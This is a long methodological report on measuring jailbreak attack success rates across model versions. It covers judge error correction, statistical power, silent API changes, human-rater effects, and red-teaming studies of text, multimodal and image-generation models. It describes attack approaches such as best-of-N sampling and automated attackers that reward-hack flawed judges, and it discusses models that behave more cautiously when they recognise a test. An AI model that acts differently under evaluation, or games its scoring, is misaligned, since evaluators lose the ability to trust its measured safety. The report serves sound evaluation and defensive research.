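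The formula also has to be applied to each request separately. If ten out of 100 requests succeed on half of their tries and the other ninety never succeed, the average success rate per try is 5%. Putting 5% into the formula predicts that 99.4% of the requests will succeed within 100 tries, but the true figure is 10% because only those ten can succeed.

By contrast, estimating *p* for each request from a short test tends to give too low an ASR, because it treats any request with no successes so far as impossible. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tries per request to predict the ASR at 1,000 tries. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, this simple method predicted 77%, but the measured ASR was 93%. A method that models how difficulty varies between requests predicted 89%. Over 12 combinations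 of attack, model and judge, the second method reduced the average error from 12.0 percentage points to 1.7.

Treating tries as independent is also a strong assumption. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, which makes the next try more likely to succeed, and a provider that suspends accounts after repeated violations may end the series early. It is safest for a re-test to use the same number of tries as before and report the success rates for both a single try and the whole series.

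### What a judge's errors do to the rate

A judge has two error rates that matter here. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected ASR is then

$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two imaginary systems, A and B, which both give forbidden answers to exactly half of the attacks. The same judge scores both systems and is right 80% of the time on each, but it makes different mistakes on A than on B.

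| | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 46% |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 60% |

If A is the May version of a product and B is the September version, the tester reports a 14-point decline in safety that did not occur. Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 gave safe answers in a distinctive way, and two judges often mistook those answers for harmful ones. An update that changes the style or length of a model's answers can therefore change the ASR.

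A tester who knows both error rates can undo the distortion. Multiplying out the equation gives ASR = FPR + α(TPR − FPR), and solving for α gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For System A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for System B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an equivalent formula and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

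The correction matters most when attacks rarely succeed. If the true rate is 2% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the reported ASR is 6.7%, and almost three quarters of the reported successes are false alarms. Allowing many tries per request makes this worse. If its errors were independent, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would report an ASR of 98% after 392 tries per request, even on a system that never gave a forbidden answer.

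The tester has to estimate the error rates separately for each version, using answers that people have labelled. Using System A's error rates for both systems would give (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 73% for System B, so the correction would widen the false gap from 14 to 23 percentage points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. AI judges marked two small models' answers to biology questions, on which one model was actually 4.8 points more accurate than the other. One judge's raw verdicts put the better model 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates on both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed this confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful because the judge was hardly better than guessing on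 one of the models. A method that relies more on each model's hand-labelled answers got the direction right but estimated the lead at about 14 points. The study used exam questions rather than attacks, but the formula is the same.

The correction also magnifies random error because it divides by TPR − FPR. When that difference is 0.6, the uncertainty grows by two thirds, before accounting for uncertainty in the error rates themselves. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference for each model and making a weaker claim when it is small or varies between models.

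Changing the judge between rounds can affect the measured success rate more than changing the model. Nguyen and colleagues used several judges to score attacks that translate requests into less common languages. A keyword check, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, found 144 successes in 150 cases. An AI judge, which also considered how specific and convincing each answer was, found four. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers had just translated the request back into English. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that popular judges also define success differently, and some look for harmful content rather than whether the answer fulfills a harmful request.

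Changing the judge can also reverse a comparison between models. In another study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a ChatGPT judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results for AI judges. People checked 6,642 answers that an AI judge had flagged as harmful and agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced part of this sample. In one comparison, an attack that sends many small variations of a request had the highest raw ASR and the lowest after correction for false alarms. But the sample contains only answers that the first judge had flagged, so it leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. The study is good evidence that testers should check reported successes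 by hand, but it does not give a judge's error rate over a whole test. To measure that rate, people would also have to label some of the answers that the judge passed as safe.

Judges of pictures need the same checks, since the AI judge that Kharlapenko and colleagues used also raised many false alarms about nudity.

### How many attacks a test needs

Even with a perfect judge, an ASR varies by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which for a success rate is

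$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{ASR}(1 - \text{ASR})}{n}}$$

With 28 successes in 100 attacks, the success rate has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 19% to 37%.

Comparing two rounds takes more data, because both rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change from *p₁* to *p₂* at the usual 5% significance level, each round needs about

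$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

attacks. For a rise from 5% to 10%, this is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 attacks per round. A rise from 5% to 6% would take more than 8,000, while a rise from 5% to 20% would take about 70. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does this calculation. It also corrects for the number of comparisons, which matters because a tester who checks 20 types of harm at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed.

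The tester can often use fewer attacks by running the same ones on both versions and comparing the results attack by attack. In a hypothetical test of 400 attacks, for example, the attack success rate (ASR) rises from 5% to 8%.

| | Succeeds on new version | Fails on new version |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on old version | 18 | 2 |
| Fails on old version | 14 | 366 |

Of the 400 attacks, 12 more succeeded in the second round than in the first. If the tester treats the rounds as unrelated samples, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time, so the increase is weak evidence that the filter became less safe. But 384 of the attacks had the same result both times and give no information about the direction of change. Of the 16 that differed, 14 went from failure to success. If the versions were equally safe, each of the 16 would be equally likely to change in either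 direction, and a split at least this lopsided would occur about 0.4% of the time.

This is McNemar's test, from 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to detect whether a cheaper way of running a language model has made it less accurate. In the paper's typical case, where accuracy is near 50% and one answer in ten changes between right and wrong, treating the two runs as independent overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. Pairing the results helps less when more of them change. About 220 attacks would be enough to detect the rise from 5% to 10% if 1% of them succeeded only on the old version and 6% only on the new one.

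Kübler and colleagues also advise dropping test items whose results are unlikely to change, since running them uses resources without adding information. Safety testers should be careful with this advice, because a faulty update may let through an attack that has failed in every round so far.

Both calculations assume that each attack provides independent evidence. Ten pictures of the same harmful request in different fonts, or ten recordings of it in different accents, are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Miller handles this by grouping related items before computing the standard error. On one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was three times the one computed without grouping.

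Miller also recommends asking for several answers to each prompt and averaging the scores, which reduces the noise from random variation between answers. This estimates the same quantity more precisely, whereas counting a request as a success if any answer succeeds measures a different quantity. He advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because that changes the behaviour under test.

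A model can have a real weakness even when a test records no successful attacks. If the true success rate were 1%, a test of 300 attacks would still produce no successes about 5% of the time (0.99^300 is 0.049), so zero successes in 300 rules out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues recorded no successes against GPT-4o for 313 harmful requests paired with an unrelated image, but the true success rate could still have been almost 1%. An attacker with a 1% chance per try would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

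### Changes behind an unchanged name

A tester who records the same model name in both rounds may still have tested two different systems. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 commercial access points for text models every hour for more than four months. They found 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers, at rates between 0.8 and 2.2 per access point per year. A test repeated after six months would therefore often run on a changed system.

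Their method sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Some services also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible token. Log probabilities vary a little between requests even if nothing has changed, so the researchers collect several replies on each date and compare the averages. They then randomly reassign the replies to the two dates many times. If the reassigned groups almost never differ as much as the original ones, they conclude that something changed.

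In experiments on open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that only 23% of the reachable access points on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return log probabilities. It describes a way to detect model changes without them, using only the text of the replies. The method looks for inputs on which the model is close to switching from one output to another, because even a small change to the model then shifts how often each output appears. The paper tests the method on 131 access points covering 78 models.

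Neither method can show whether a change made the system safer. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to distinguish a retrained model from new hardware or software. A probe as harmless as the letter "x" would probably fail to detect a stricter image filter, because the filter would let it through both before and after the change. To monitor a filter, a tester could regularly send a small set of permitted but borderline pictures, since a change in the moderation threshold would affect those first. Small checks like these are most useful for deciding when to repeat the full test and for detecting that the system changed partway through a round.

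### When the test itself becomes familiar

Running an identical test twice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer who, between two rounds, trains the system on data that includes the test. The score then improves for a reason that has little to do with what the test was meant to measure. The same thing can easily happen with a list of attacks when developers deliberately patch the ones on it. The new ASR is correct for those attacks, but it no longer represents the wider set that the list once stood for.

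A model may also recognize that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the attacks before, and behave more cautiously than it would with an ordinary user. Suppose a model complies with 10% of attacks it takes for real requests and 2% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes one test in five, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%. If the next version recognizes three in five, the ASR falls to 5.2%, although the new version treats real attackers exactly as the old one did. Testing both versions on the same attacks, or using more attacks, would only make the tester more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the new version is safer.

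Chouldechova and colleagues would call this a failure of validity, because the test conditions no longer represent the conditions of use. Testers can reduce the problem by writing attacks that resemble real traffic and keeping some of them private. If the ASR falls on the published attacks but not on private ones of similar difficulty, a likely explanation is that the model was trained on the published list or recognizes it. If both rates fall, test recognition is harder to rule out, because the model might also recognize the private attacks as artificial.

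### What to record, and what a weaker test can support

Many of these problems cannot be fixed afterwards unless the tester kept detailed records. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the saved data were not enough. The table lists what a tester should record in every round.

| Record | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
| Model version and date | The provider may change the model without changing its name |
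| Interface, system prompt and temperature | An app and a developer interface may have different safeguards and settings |
| Filter setting, if known | A moved threshold can change the ASR while the model stays the same |
| Attack list and number of tries | More tries raise the ASR, and a new list may be easier or harder |
| Judge version, instructions and error rates | A new judge can raise, lower or reverse a difference |
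| Refusals of harmful and harmless requests | A lower ASR may only reflect more overblocking |
| Every prompt and every output | A later tester can score old and new outputs with the same judge |

Interpreting the refusal rate for attacks requires also testing harmless requests in the same format. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a Mistral model refused 38% of harmful requests in plain text and 91% of the same kind of requests in encoded form. Only tests with encoded harmless requests can show whether the model recognized the harm or rejected anything in that format.

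Very little monitoring meets all of these conditions. Outside testers can't see filter settings, providers withdraw old versions, and labelling hundreds of answers for every release is expensive. A critic could fairly object that requiring all of the conditions would end most monitoring, and that a rough warning is better than none.

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to rates that people want to compare. Red-teaming can also show that a weakness exists, and one confirmed success is enough for that. If an image attack that the developer had reported as fixed produces a forbidden picture in September, the developer has a weakness to repair, whatever the ASR was in May. Two rounds also don't have to be identical to be compared. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French but can use one definition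 for both. A tester may likewise replace an outdated judge, as long as the new one applies the same definition of success and the tester measures its errors.

Large changes can also be detected despite fairly careless measurement. Suppose a perfect judge reports 5% in one round, and a new, unchecked judge reports 40% in the next. If the true rate had stayed at 5%, the new judge would have to wrongly flag at least 37% of the safe answers, and at most one in eight of its reported successes would be real. Reading 40 of those reported successes would be enough to tell whether this had happened. A rise from 5% to 7% is too small to check this way. Unless the tester has the old outputs, a stable judge and a few thousand attacks, they should report no detectable change.

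## What happened when the same attacks were run on successive models?

Researchers who ran the same attacks on successive models have reached opposite conclusions. One team found that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to image prompts three times as often as GPT-4o. Another team, which tested only text, found newer models generally harder to attack, and GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o in OpenAI's own image tests. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each team counted as a successful attack and who judged the results.

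### One set of prompts, two generations

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports the most direct test. The three researchers work at Appen, which supplies training data and human ratings to AI developers. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers wrote 363 scenarios about illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Each scenario has a text-only version and one that combines text with an image, both using the same attack strategy, for a total of 726 prompts. The team sent all the prompts to four models and later to a successor of each.

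People then rated every answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had written it. Seventeen raters in the first phase and 12 in the second produced 82,256 ratings in total. The ASR is in effect the share of ratings above 1. The table gives it in percent, with changes in percentage points.

| Models | Prompts | Earlier model | Later model | Change | Margin of error |
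|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | Image and text | 9 | 27 | +18 | ±5 |
| | Text only | 30 | 26 | −4 | ±7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Image and text | 5 | 19 | +14 | ±5 |
| | Text only | 12 | 20 | +8 | ±5 |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | Image and text | 61 | 50 | −11 | ±7 |
| | Text only | 63 | 60 | −3 | ±7 |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | Image and text | 47 | 35 | −12 | ±7 |
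| | Text only | 31 | 33 | +2 | ±7 |

With both kinds of prompt combined, the rate rose from 19% to 27% for GPT and from 9% to 19% for Claude. It fell from 62% to 55% for Pixtral and from 39% to 34% for Qwen.

The last column, which is not in the paper, gives a 95% margin that treats each of the 363 prompts as a single yes-or-no trial and the two phases as unrelated samples. This margin is cautious because several people rated each answer and both generations received the same prompts. Even so, all four changes on image prompts and Claude's change on text are too large to be sampling error, and would remain so after a correction for making eight comparisons. The other three text changes could easily be chance.

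The image results depend mostly on how models treat harmful words that accompany a picture or appear inside it. In 211 of the 363 image prompts, the harmful request is in the typed text and the picture is harmless, although the picture sometimes supplies a detail such as who the request is about. Another 89 put the harmful text inside the image, and only 63 pair a harmful picture with a harmless or ambiguous caption.

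"Successor" is also a loose term here. Mistral released Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large in the same year, and they differ in size. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists gpt-5-main, a fast model, as the successor to GPT-4o, but states that developers who use OpenAI's API get gpt-5-thinking, which succeeds o3. Ford and colleagues used the API and write only "GPT-5", so they may have compared models from two product lines rather than two versions of one.

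### Mistakes in the paper

Some of the paper's text contradicts its tables. In the text on the first phase, GPT-4o's ASR is 6.7% on image prompts and 4.3% on text prompts, but in the table it is 9% and 30%. Claude's ASR is below 3% on both in the text, but 5% and 12% in the table. Pixtral 12B's ASR on image prompts is 72% in the text and 61% in the table.

The confusion probably comes from an earlier report on the first phase alone, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025). It used a statistical model to estimate the probability of a successful attack at 6.7% for GPT-4o, 2.8% for Claude and 71.5% for Pixtral. The later paper seems to mix such estimates with observed rates. Its headline changes match the table, so this mistake does not affect them.

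Ford and colleagues also write that text prompts worked better than image prompts on every first-phase model, but on Qwen VL Plus, image prompts succeeded 47% of the time and text prompts 31%. Van Doren and Ford had already pointed out this exception. In a smaller discrepancy, the table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ASR as 9%, but the paper's count of ratings gives 10.7%, which reduces Claude's rise from 10 points to 8.5.

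The statistical analysis is the weakest part, and the raw rates are safer to use. The team fitted a statistical model that allows for strict and lenient raters and for easy and hard prompts, but they report that it did not fully converge, meaning the software had not settled on final estimates. A table that seems to compare how harmful the eight AI models are also contains differences in how often they refused. Its gap of 7.91 between GPT-4o and GPT-5, for example, is the difference between their refusal estimates.

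### A new panel of raters

The refusal analysis covers 29 participants, 17 raters from the first phase and 12 different raters from the second. A stricter second panel would make every later model look worse. Because nobody rated both generations, adjusting for individual raters cannot fully correct for a difference in strictness between the two panels.

People often rate the same attack differently. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), three people reviewed each of 1,000 attacks on two text models and often disagreed about whether the attack had succeeded. In the Appen study, raters gave the same answer identical scores about 46% of the time for the two Pixtral models, compared with 79% for GPT-4o and 62% for GPT-5. Across all eight models, raters disagreed most often about whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful.

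*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, shows how much this matters. The team compared English with Mexican Spanish, using the same prompts and the same four later models. They had ratings from 12 English speakers but kept only nine, chosen to match the Spanish-speaking panel in age and gender. The next table shows the changes between generations, in percentage points, for each panel.

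| Models | Prompts | Change with 12 raters | Change with 9 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Image and text | +18 | +10 |
| | Text only | −4 | −12 |
| Claude | Image and text | +14 | +4 |
| | Text only | +8 | −3 |
| Pixtral | Image and text | −11 | −16 |
| | Text only | −3 | −8 |
| Qwen | Image and text | −12 | −14 |
| | Text only | +2 | −1 |

Claude's rise nearly disappears, and neither of its remaining changes exceeds the margin of error. GPT's rise on image prompts shrinks by almost half but is still about twice the margin. The falls for Pixtral and Qwen on image prompts appear with both panels.

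If both papers use the same ratings, as the counts suggest, we can work out how the three omitted raters voted. They found some harm in about 52% of GPT-5's answers, while the other nine raters found it in 18%. The figures are 43% and 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap is smaller for Pixtral Large, at 68% and 50%. Strict raters therefore raise the rate most for models that rarely give clearly harmful answers but give many that a strict person might object to. Because the effect is uneven, it is not enough to argue that a stricter panel would have raised the rates of all four families.

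In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford and colleagues conclude that the attack success rate fell in three of the four model families, including a drop from 19.2% to 14.7% for GPT. But the 19.2% is for English alone, while the 14.7% averages English and Spanish. GPT-5's rate in English was 18.1%, so GPT hardly changed overall. Its rate in Spanish was 11.2%, as judged by a different panel of raters. The models also ranked differently in the two languages, with Pixtral Large the most vulnerable in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish. A generally lenient Spanish panel would not explain the different ranking.

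The team kept all the answers, so it could still fix the rater problem by having the second panel rate a few hundred answers from the first phase. The team could then measure how much stricter the second panel was, and on which models.

### Fewer refusals, more mild harm

Raters who scored an answer as harmless also marked whether it was a flat refusal, in which the model declined without engaging with the request. The table covers the same 82,256 ratings and gives the percentage of each model's ratings in four groups.

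| Model | Flat refusal | Other harmless answer | Mildly harmful | Moderately harmful or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8 | 17.9 | 4.0 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 | 73.0 | 13.9 | 12.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.9 | 76.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4 | 79.5 | 11.0 | 8.2 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.1 | 35.5 | 9.0 | 53.4 |
| Pixtral Large | 0.8 | 44.3 | 11.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1 | 30.2 | 7.8 | 30.9 |
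| Qwen Omni | 40.0 | 26.1 | 7.0 | 26.9 |

GPT's overall increase comes entirely from answers that raters called mildly harmful, which the rating scale defines as having a "minor, negligible impact". The share rated extremely harmful fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. If only answers rated moderately harmful or worse had counted as successful attacks, GPT's rate would have fallen from 15.2% to 12.7%. Claude's rate rose under both the original and the stricter definition, at least with all 12 raters included.

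In Ford and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o and both Qwen models refused far more often than either Claude model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the second phase although it almost never refused outright. This contradicts their claim that the Claude models refused most often in both phases and received low harm ratings as a result.

GPT almost stopped refusing outright, which fits a deliberate change in OpenAI's training. OpenAI had trained earlier models either to help fully or to refuse. For GPT-5, it used "safe-completions", a form of training based on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request is allowed. A model trained this way might explain a dangerous subject in general terms and leave out the instructions. Raters can more easily find something to object to in a page of general explanation than in a one-line refusal.

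Refusals also help explain why GPT's increase was concentrated in image prompts. According to the team's refusal analysis, GPT-4o flatly refused about 83% of image prompts and 40% of text prompts. Its ASR on image prompts was therefore low, at 9%, largely because it refused when a picture was attached. Some models in the blank-image study by Zhang and colleagues did the same even with harmless questions. GPT-5 almost never refused flatly in either format, and attacks on it succeeded at nearly the same rate in both.

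Among answers that were not flat refusals, the share rated harmful fell from 52% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5. This comparison favors GPT-5 because it answered nearly every prompt, while GPT-4o refused more of them. For Claude, the share rose from 12% to 19%, so the drop in refusals probably does not fully explain its overall 8.5-point increase. If the answers that replaced Claude's old refusals were harmful as often as its other answers, they would account for only about 2 of those 8.5 points. They would account for more if the older model had refused the most dangerous prompts.

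The refusal counts also depend on the raters. Van Doren and Ford report that in the first phase, more than half of the raters' disagreements about Claude 3.5 Sonnet were over whether an answer was a complete refusal or a harmless reply. A change in how raters used the refusal label could explain part of Claude's drop in refusals. It could hardly explain GPT's drop from 63% to 0.4%, because the second panel still used the label in 40% of its ratings of Qwen Omni.

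Van Doren and Ford recommend reporting refusals separately from the harmfulness of the answers a model gives. That would distinguish a model that has learned to answer safely from one that answers less often. Neither phase included ordinary harmless requests, so it is unclear from the data whether the older models, which refused many prompts, also refused harmless ones.

### Eleven text attacks on twelve models

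*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a more consistent improvement but tested only text attacks. It applied 11 published jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and ran the resulting 660 attacks on four Llama models and eight GPT models. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a model family.

*JailMeter* defines success much more narrowly than Ford and colleagues did. The answer must be complete and address the original harmful question. Some jailbreak methods rewrite a request so heavily that the model answers a different, harmless question, which *JailMeter* counts as a failure. Partly for this reason, several methods scored well below the rates their inventors had reported.

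The decline may not be purely a gain in safety. The researchers built the attacks with the help of two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini, so the attacks may be less suited to newer ones. The methods were also public, which gave developers time to train against them. Attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models could not follow the complicated instructions and gave useless replies. With only 60 questions per method, the success rate for a single method on a single model can also be off by as much as 13 percentage points either way.

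The judge was a small language model that agreed with human labels on 95% of 330 test answers. All of those answers came from GPT-4o-mini, so the judge's accuracy on answers from newer models, which may write in a different style, is unknown.

### OpenAI's image scores

OpenAI tests its models with forbidden requests that combine text and an image. An AI judge checks each answer against the company's policies, and the score is the percentage of answers the judge does not find unsafe. OpenAI says that gpt-5-main did as well as GPT-4o or slightly better, and that gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than o3. The scores below are from a copy of the results in Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, an online benchmark listing.

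| Type of request | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 98.9 | 98.6 | 93.5 | 96.8 |
| Extremism | 96.4 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 98.0 |
| Illicit content | 94.6 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 98.8 |
| Attack planning | 95.6 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Self-harm | 98.0 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 99.6 |
| Erotic content | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 99.4 |

Averaged over the six categories, the share of unsafe answers fell from 2.8% for GPT-4o to 0.8% for gpt-5-main, and from 3.0% for o3 to 1.2% for gpt-5-thinking. If Ford and colleagues did test gpt-5-thinking, the closest match to their comparison is GPT-4o against gpt-5-thinking. In that comparison, the unsafe share for hate rises from 1.1% to 3.2%, while the other categories improve or stay about the same.

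OpenAI has repeated the test on later versions. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. None of the six image scores changed by more than 0.8 points, and two fell slightly. The change was clearer on text jailbreaks, where unsafe answers to prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.4% to 4.3%. So re-testing only with images would have missed most of the improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1's image results were generally level with its predecessor's, except that the thinking version got worse on self-harm requests with images.

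These tests are useful as regression tests, since the same company can run the same test on every version. They are weaker evidence of how well the models resist attack, because OpenAI wrote the policies, trained the models on them and supplied the judge. It also does not say how many image prompts it used, so outsiders cannot tell which of the small differences are due to chance. Scores this close to 100 also leave little room to show progress. OpenAI planned to stop publishing its standard text test because recent models passed almost all of it.

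### Why the results disagree

Suppose a model responds to a dangerous question with two paragraphs of general background and no instructions. A strict rater in the Appen study might call this mildly harmful, which would count toward the attack success rate. OpenAI's judge would probably pass the answer if the policy allows general information. *JailMeter* would count the attack as a failure because the answer is incomplete. A model that moves from flat refusals to answers like this one would then score worse in the Appen study and the same on the other two measures.

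The *JailMeter* test set shows how much judges can differ on the same answers. Human labellers found 73 successful attacks among the 330 answers, or 22%. Based on published error rates, a judge from the benchmark JailbreakRadar, which tends to count any cooperative answer as a success, would have put the rate at 92%. One from HarmBench would have put it at 34%, and one from StrongREJECT, which requires specific and convincing content, at about 8%. The labellers followed *JailMeter*'s own definition of success, so the comparison favours its judge and does not prove that the others are wrong by their own standards.

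The prompts also differ. The Appen red-teamers used strategies such as role-play and persuasion, while OpenAI describes its image test only as forbidden combinations of text and image. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford and colleagues found that the choice of scenario explained more of the variation in results than the choice of model. Two teams using different scenarios could therefore find different trends across the same two models, even with the same judge.

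OpenAI's own results were less favourable when it used harder prompts. On long conversations that resemble real use, gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, though it did better on requests for help with crimes. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual content and judged the violations low in severity. This resembles the Appen ratings, in which GPT-5 produced more mild harm and less serious harm. However, the Appen severity counts combine image and text prompts, so they don't show whether GPT-5's serious failures on image prompts rose or fell.

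OpenAI also had the same people judge two models at once, so a stricter or more lenient panel could not have produced the difference between them. Twenty-five red-teamers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help with planning violent attacks. They saw answers from gpt-5-thinking and o3 side by side, without knowing which was which, and rated gpt-5-thinking, the newer model, as safer 65% of the time. OpenAI attributes this mainly to how much detail the answers contained and to the safe-completions training. The exercise covered only one kind of harm, and OpenAI organized it.

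## Did newer image generators become harder to misuse?

The most direct evidence on commercial image generators comes from White Circle, a Paris startup. It sells software for testing and monitoring AI products, according to Tech.eu's *White Circle lands $11M to help companies secure AI systems* (2026). In September 2026 its researchers published RISE, the study whose threshold experiment showed that a stricter filter setting can block an attack on an unchanged model. Most of the study measures how often an automated attacker can get forbidden pictures, mainly female nudity, out of generators from OpenAI and Google. In October the company attacked newer models from both developers and reported higher success rates than on their predecessors. OpenAI's own tests of one of these models are weak evidence of the opposite.

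### Judges that see nudity where people don't

Earlier studies of attacks on DALL·E 3, an OpenAI generator from 2023, reported much higher success rates than White Circle found: 31% for an attack program called RPG-RT and 86% for another called FGPI. Kharlapenko and colleagues at White Circle suspected that the difference came from the judges used to decide whether an attack had succeeded. To check the judges, they sorted about 1,300 generated images into three categories (harmless or weak, borderline, and explicit) and counted only the explicit ones as violations.

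They then compared the image judges from earlier studies with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general Google model. They had given Gemini strict written criteria, revised these in pilot runs whenever harmless images scored well, and then frozen them. The first number in each table cell is precision, the percentage of flagged images that people also found explicit. The second is recall, the percentage of explicit images that the judge flagged.

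| Judge | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with strict criteria | 67 / 70 | 68 / 71 | 56 / 91 |
| NudeNet | 67 / 8 | 71 / 24 | 17 / 5 |
| InternVL2 | 35 / 79 | 33 / 95 | 29 / 95 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25 / 11 | 63 / 57 | 28 / 77 |
| Q16-CLIP | 27 / 57 | 80 / 19 | 22 / 9 |

The DALL·E 3 column covers 189 images, of which 53 were explicit. The percentages imply that NudeNet flagged only about six images, roughly four of them correctly. InternVL2 flagged about 120, with roughly 42 correct, and Gemini flagged about 55, with roughly 37 correct. Gemini is the best of the five detectors on this set but still far from reliable. Its recall is probably overstated, because the team deliberately included many images that Gemini had scored highly, leaving fewer low-scoring images among which it could have missed explicit ones. The columns for the two newer generators include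 only 21 and 22 explicit images.

A judge's mistakes do more damage when an attack program learns from them. The program writes a request, the generator draws a picture and the judge scores it. Training then makes the program more likely to write requests like the ones that scored well, and the score is its only measure of success. If it had learned from InternVL2's verdicts on those 189 images, about 78 of its 120 rewards would have been for pictures that people did not find explicit. Such pictures are also easier to get, since a working filter should not block them. The program therefore writes more requests that produce harmless images the judge wrongly marks as explicit, and its reported success rate rises while the number of real violations does not, a problem researchers call reward hacking. With a judge like NudeNet, the program would have had almost nothing to learn from, because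 NudeNet would have rewarded only four of the 53 real violations.

One older program, Curiosity, showed the effect most clearly. Against an open image generator, its success rate was 100% according to its own judge and 0% according to Gemini. Kharlapenko and colleagues then retrained it with Gemini as the judge, and this retrained version scored the 13.0% at the permissive setting in the threshold experiment. The same retraining raised the success rate of their version of FGPI, the other program in that experiment, from 2.9% to 8.3%, and that of RPG-RT on DALL·E 3 from 0.3% to 1.7%. These gains may be somewhat inflated, since Gemini was the judge in both training and testing.

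Replacing a judge with a newer one can also spoil a re-test. The team had several AI models score the same 582 images, of which 216 were explicit. At a threshold of 0.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 84% of the explicit images and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview found 30%. Counting false alarms, the older judge would have reported about 260 successes and the newer one about 65. Some judges were unusable. GPT-4.1, for example, refused to score 242 of the images.

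### What happened to the older attacks

Bad judges explain only some of the high success rates in earlier work. The next table shows three attack programs, each scored first by its own judge and then by Gemini.

| Program | Target | Success by its own judge | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Open generator, permissive filter | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI, rebuilt | Open generator, permissive filter | 55 of 75 prompts | 5 of 75 prompts |
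| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts | 3 of 990 images |

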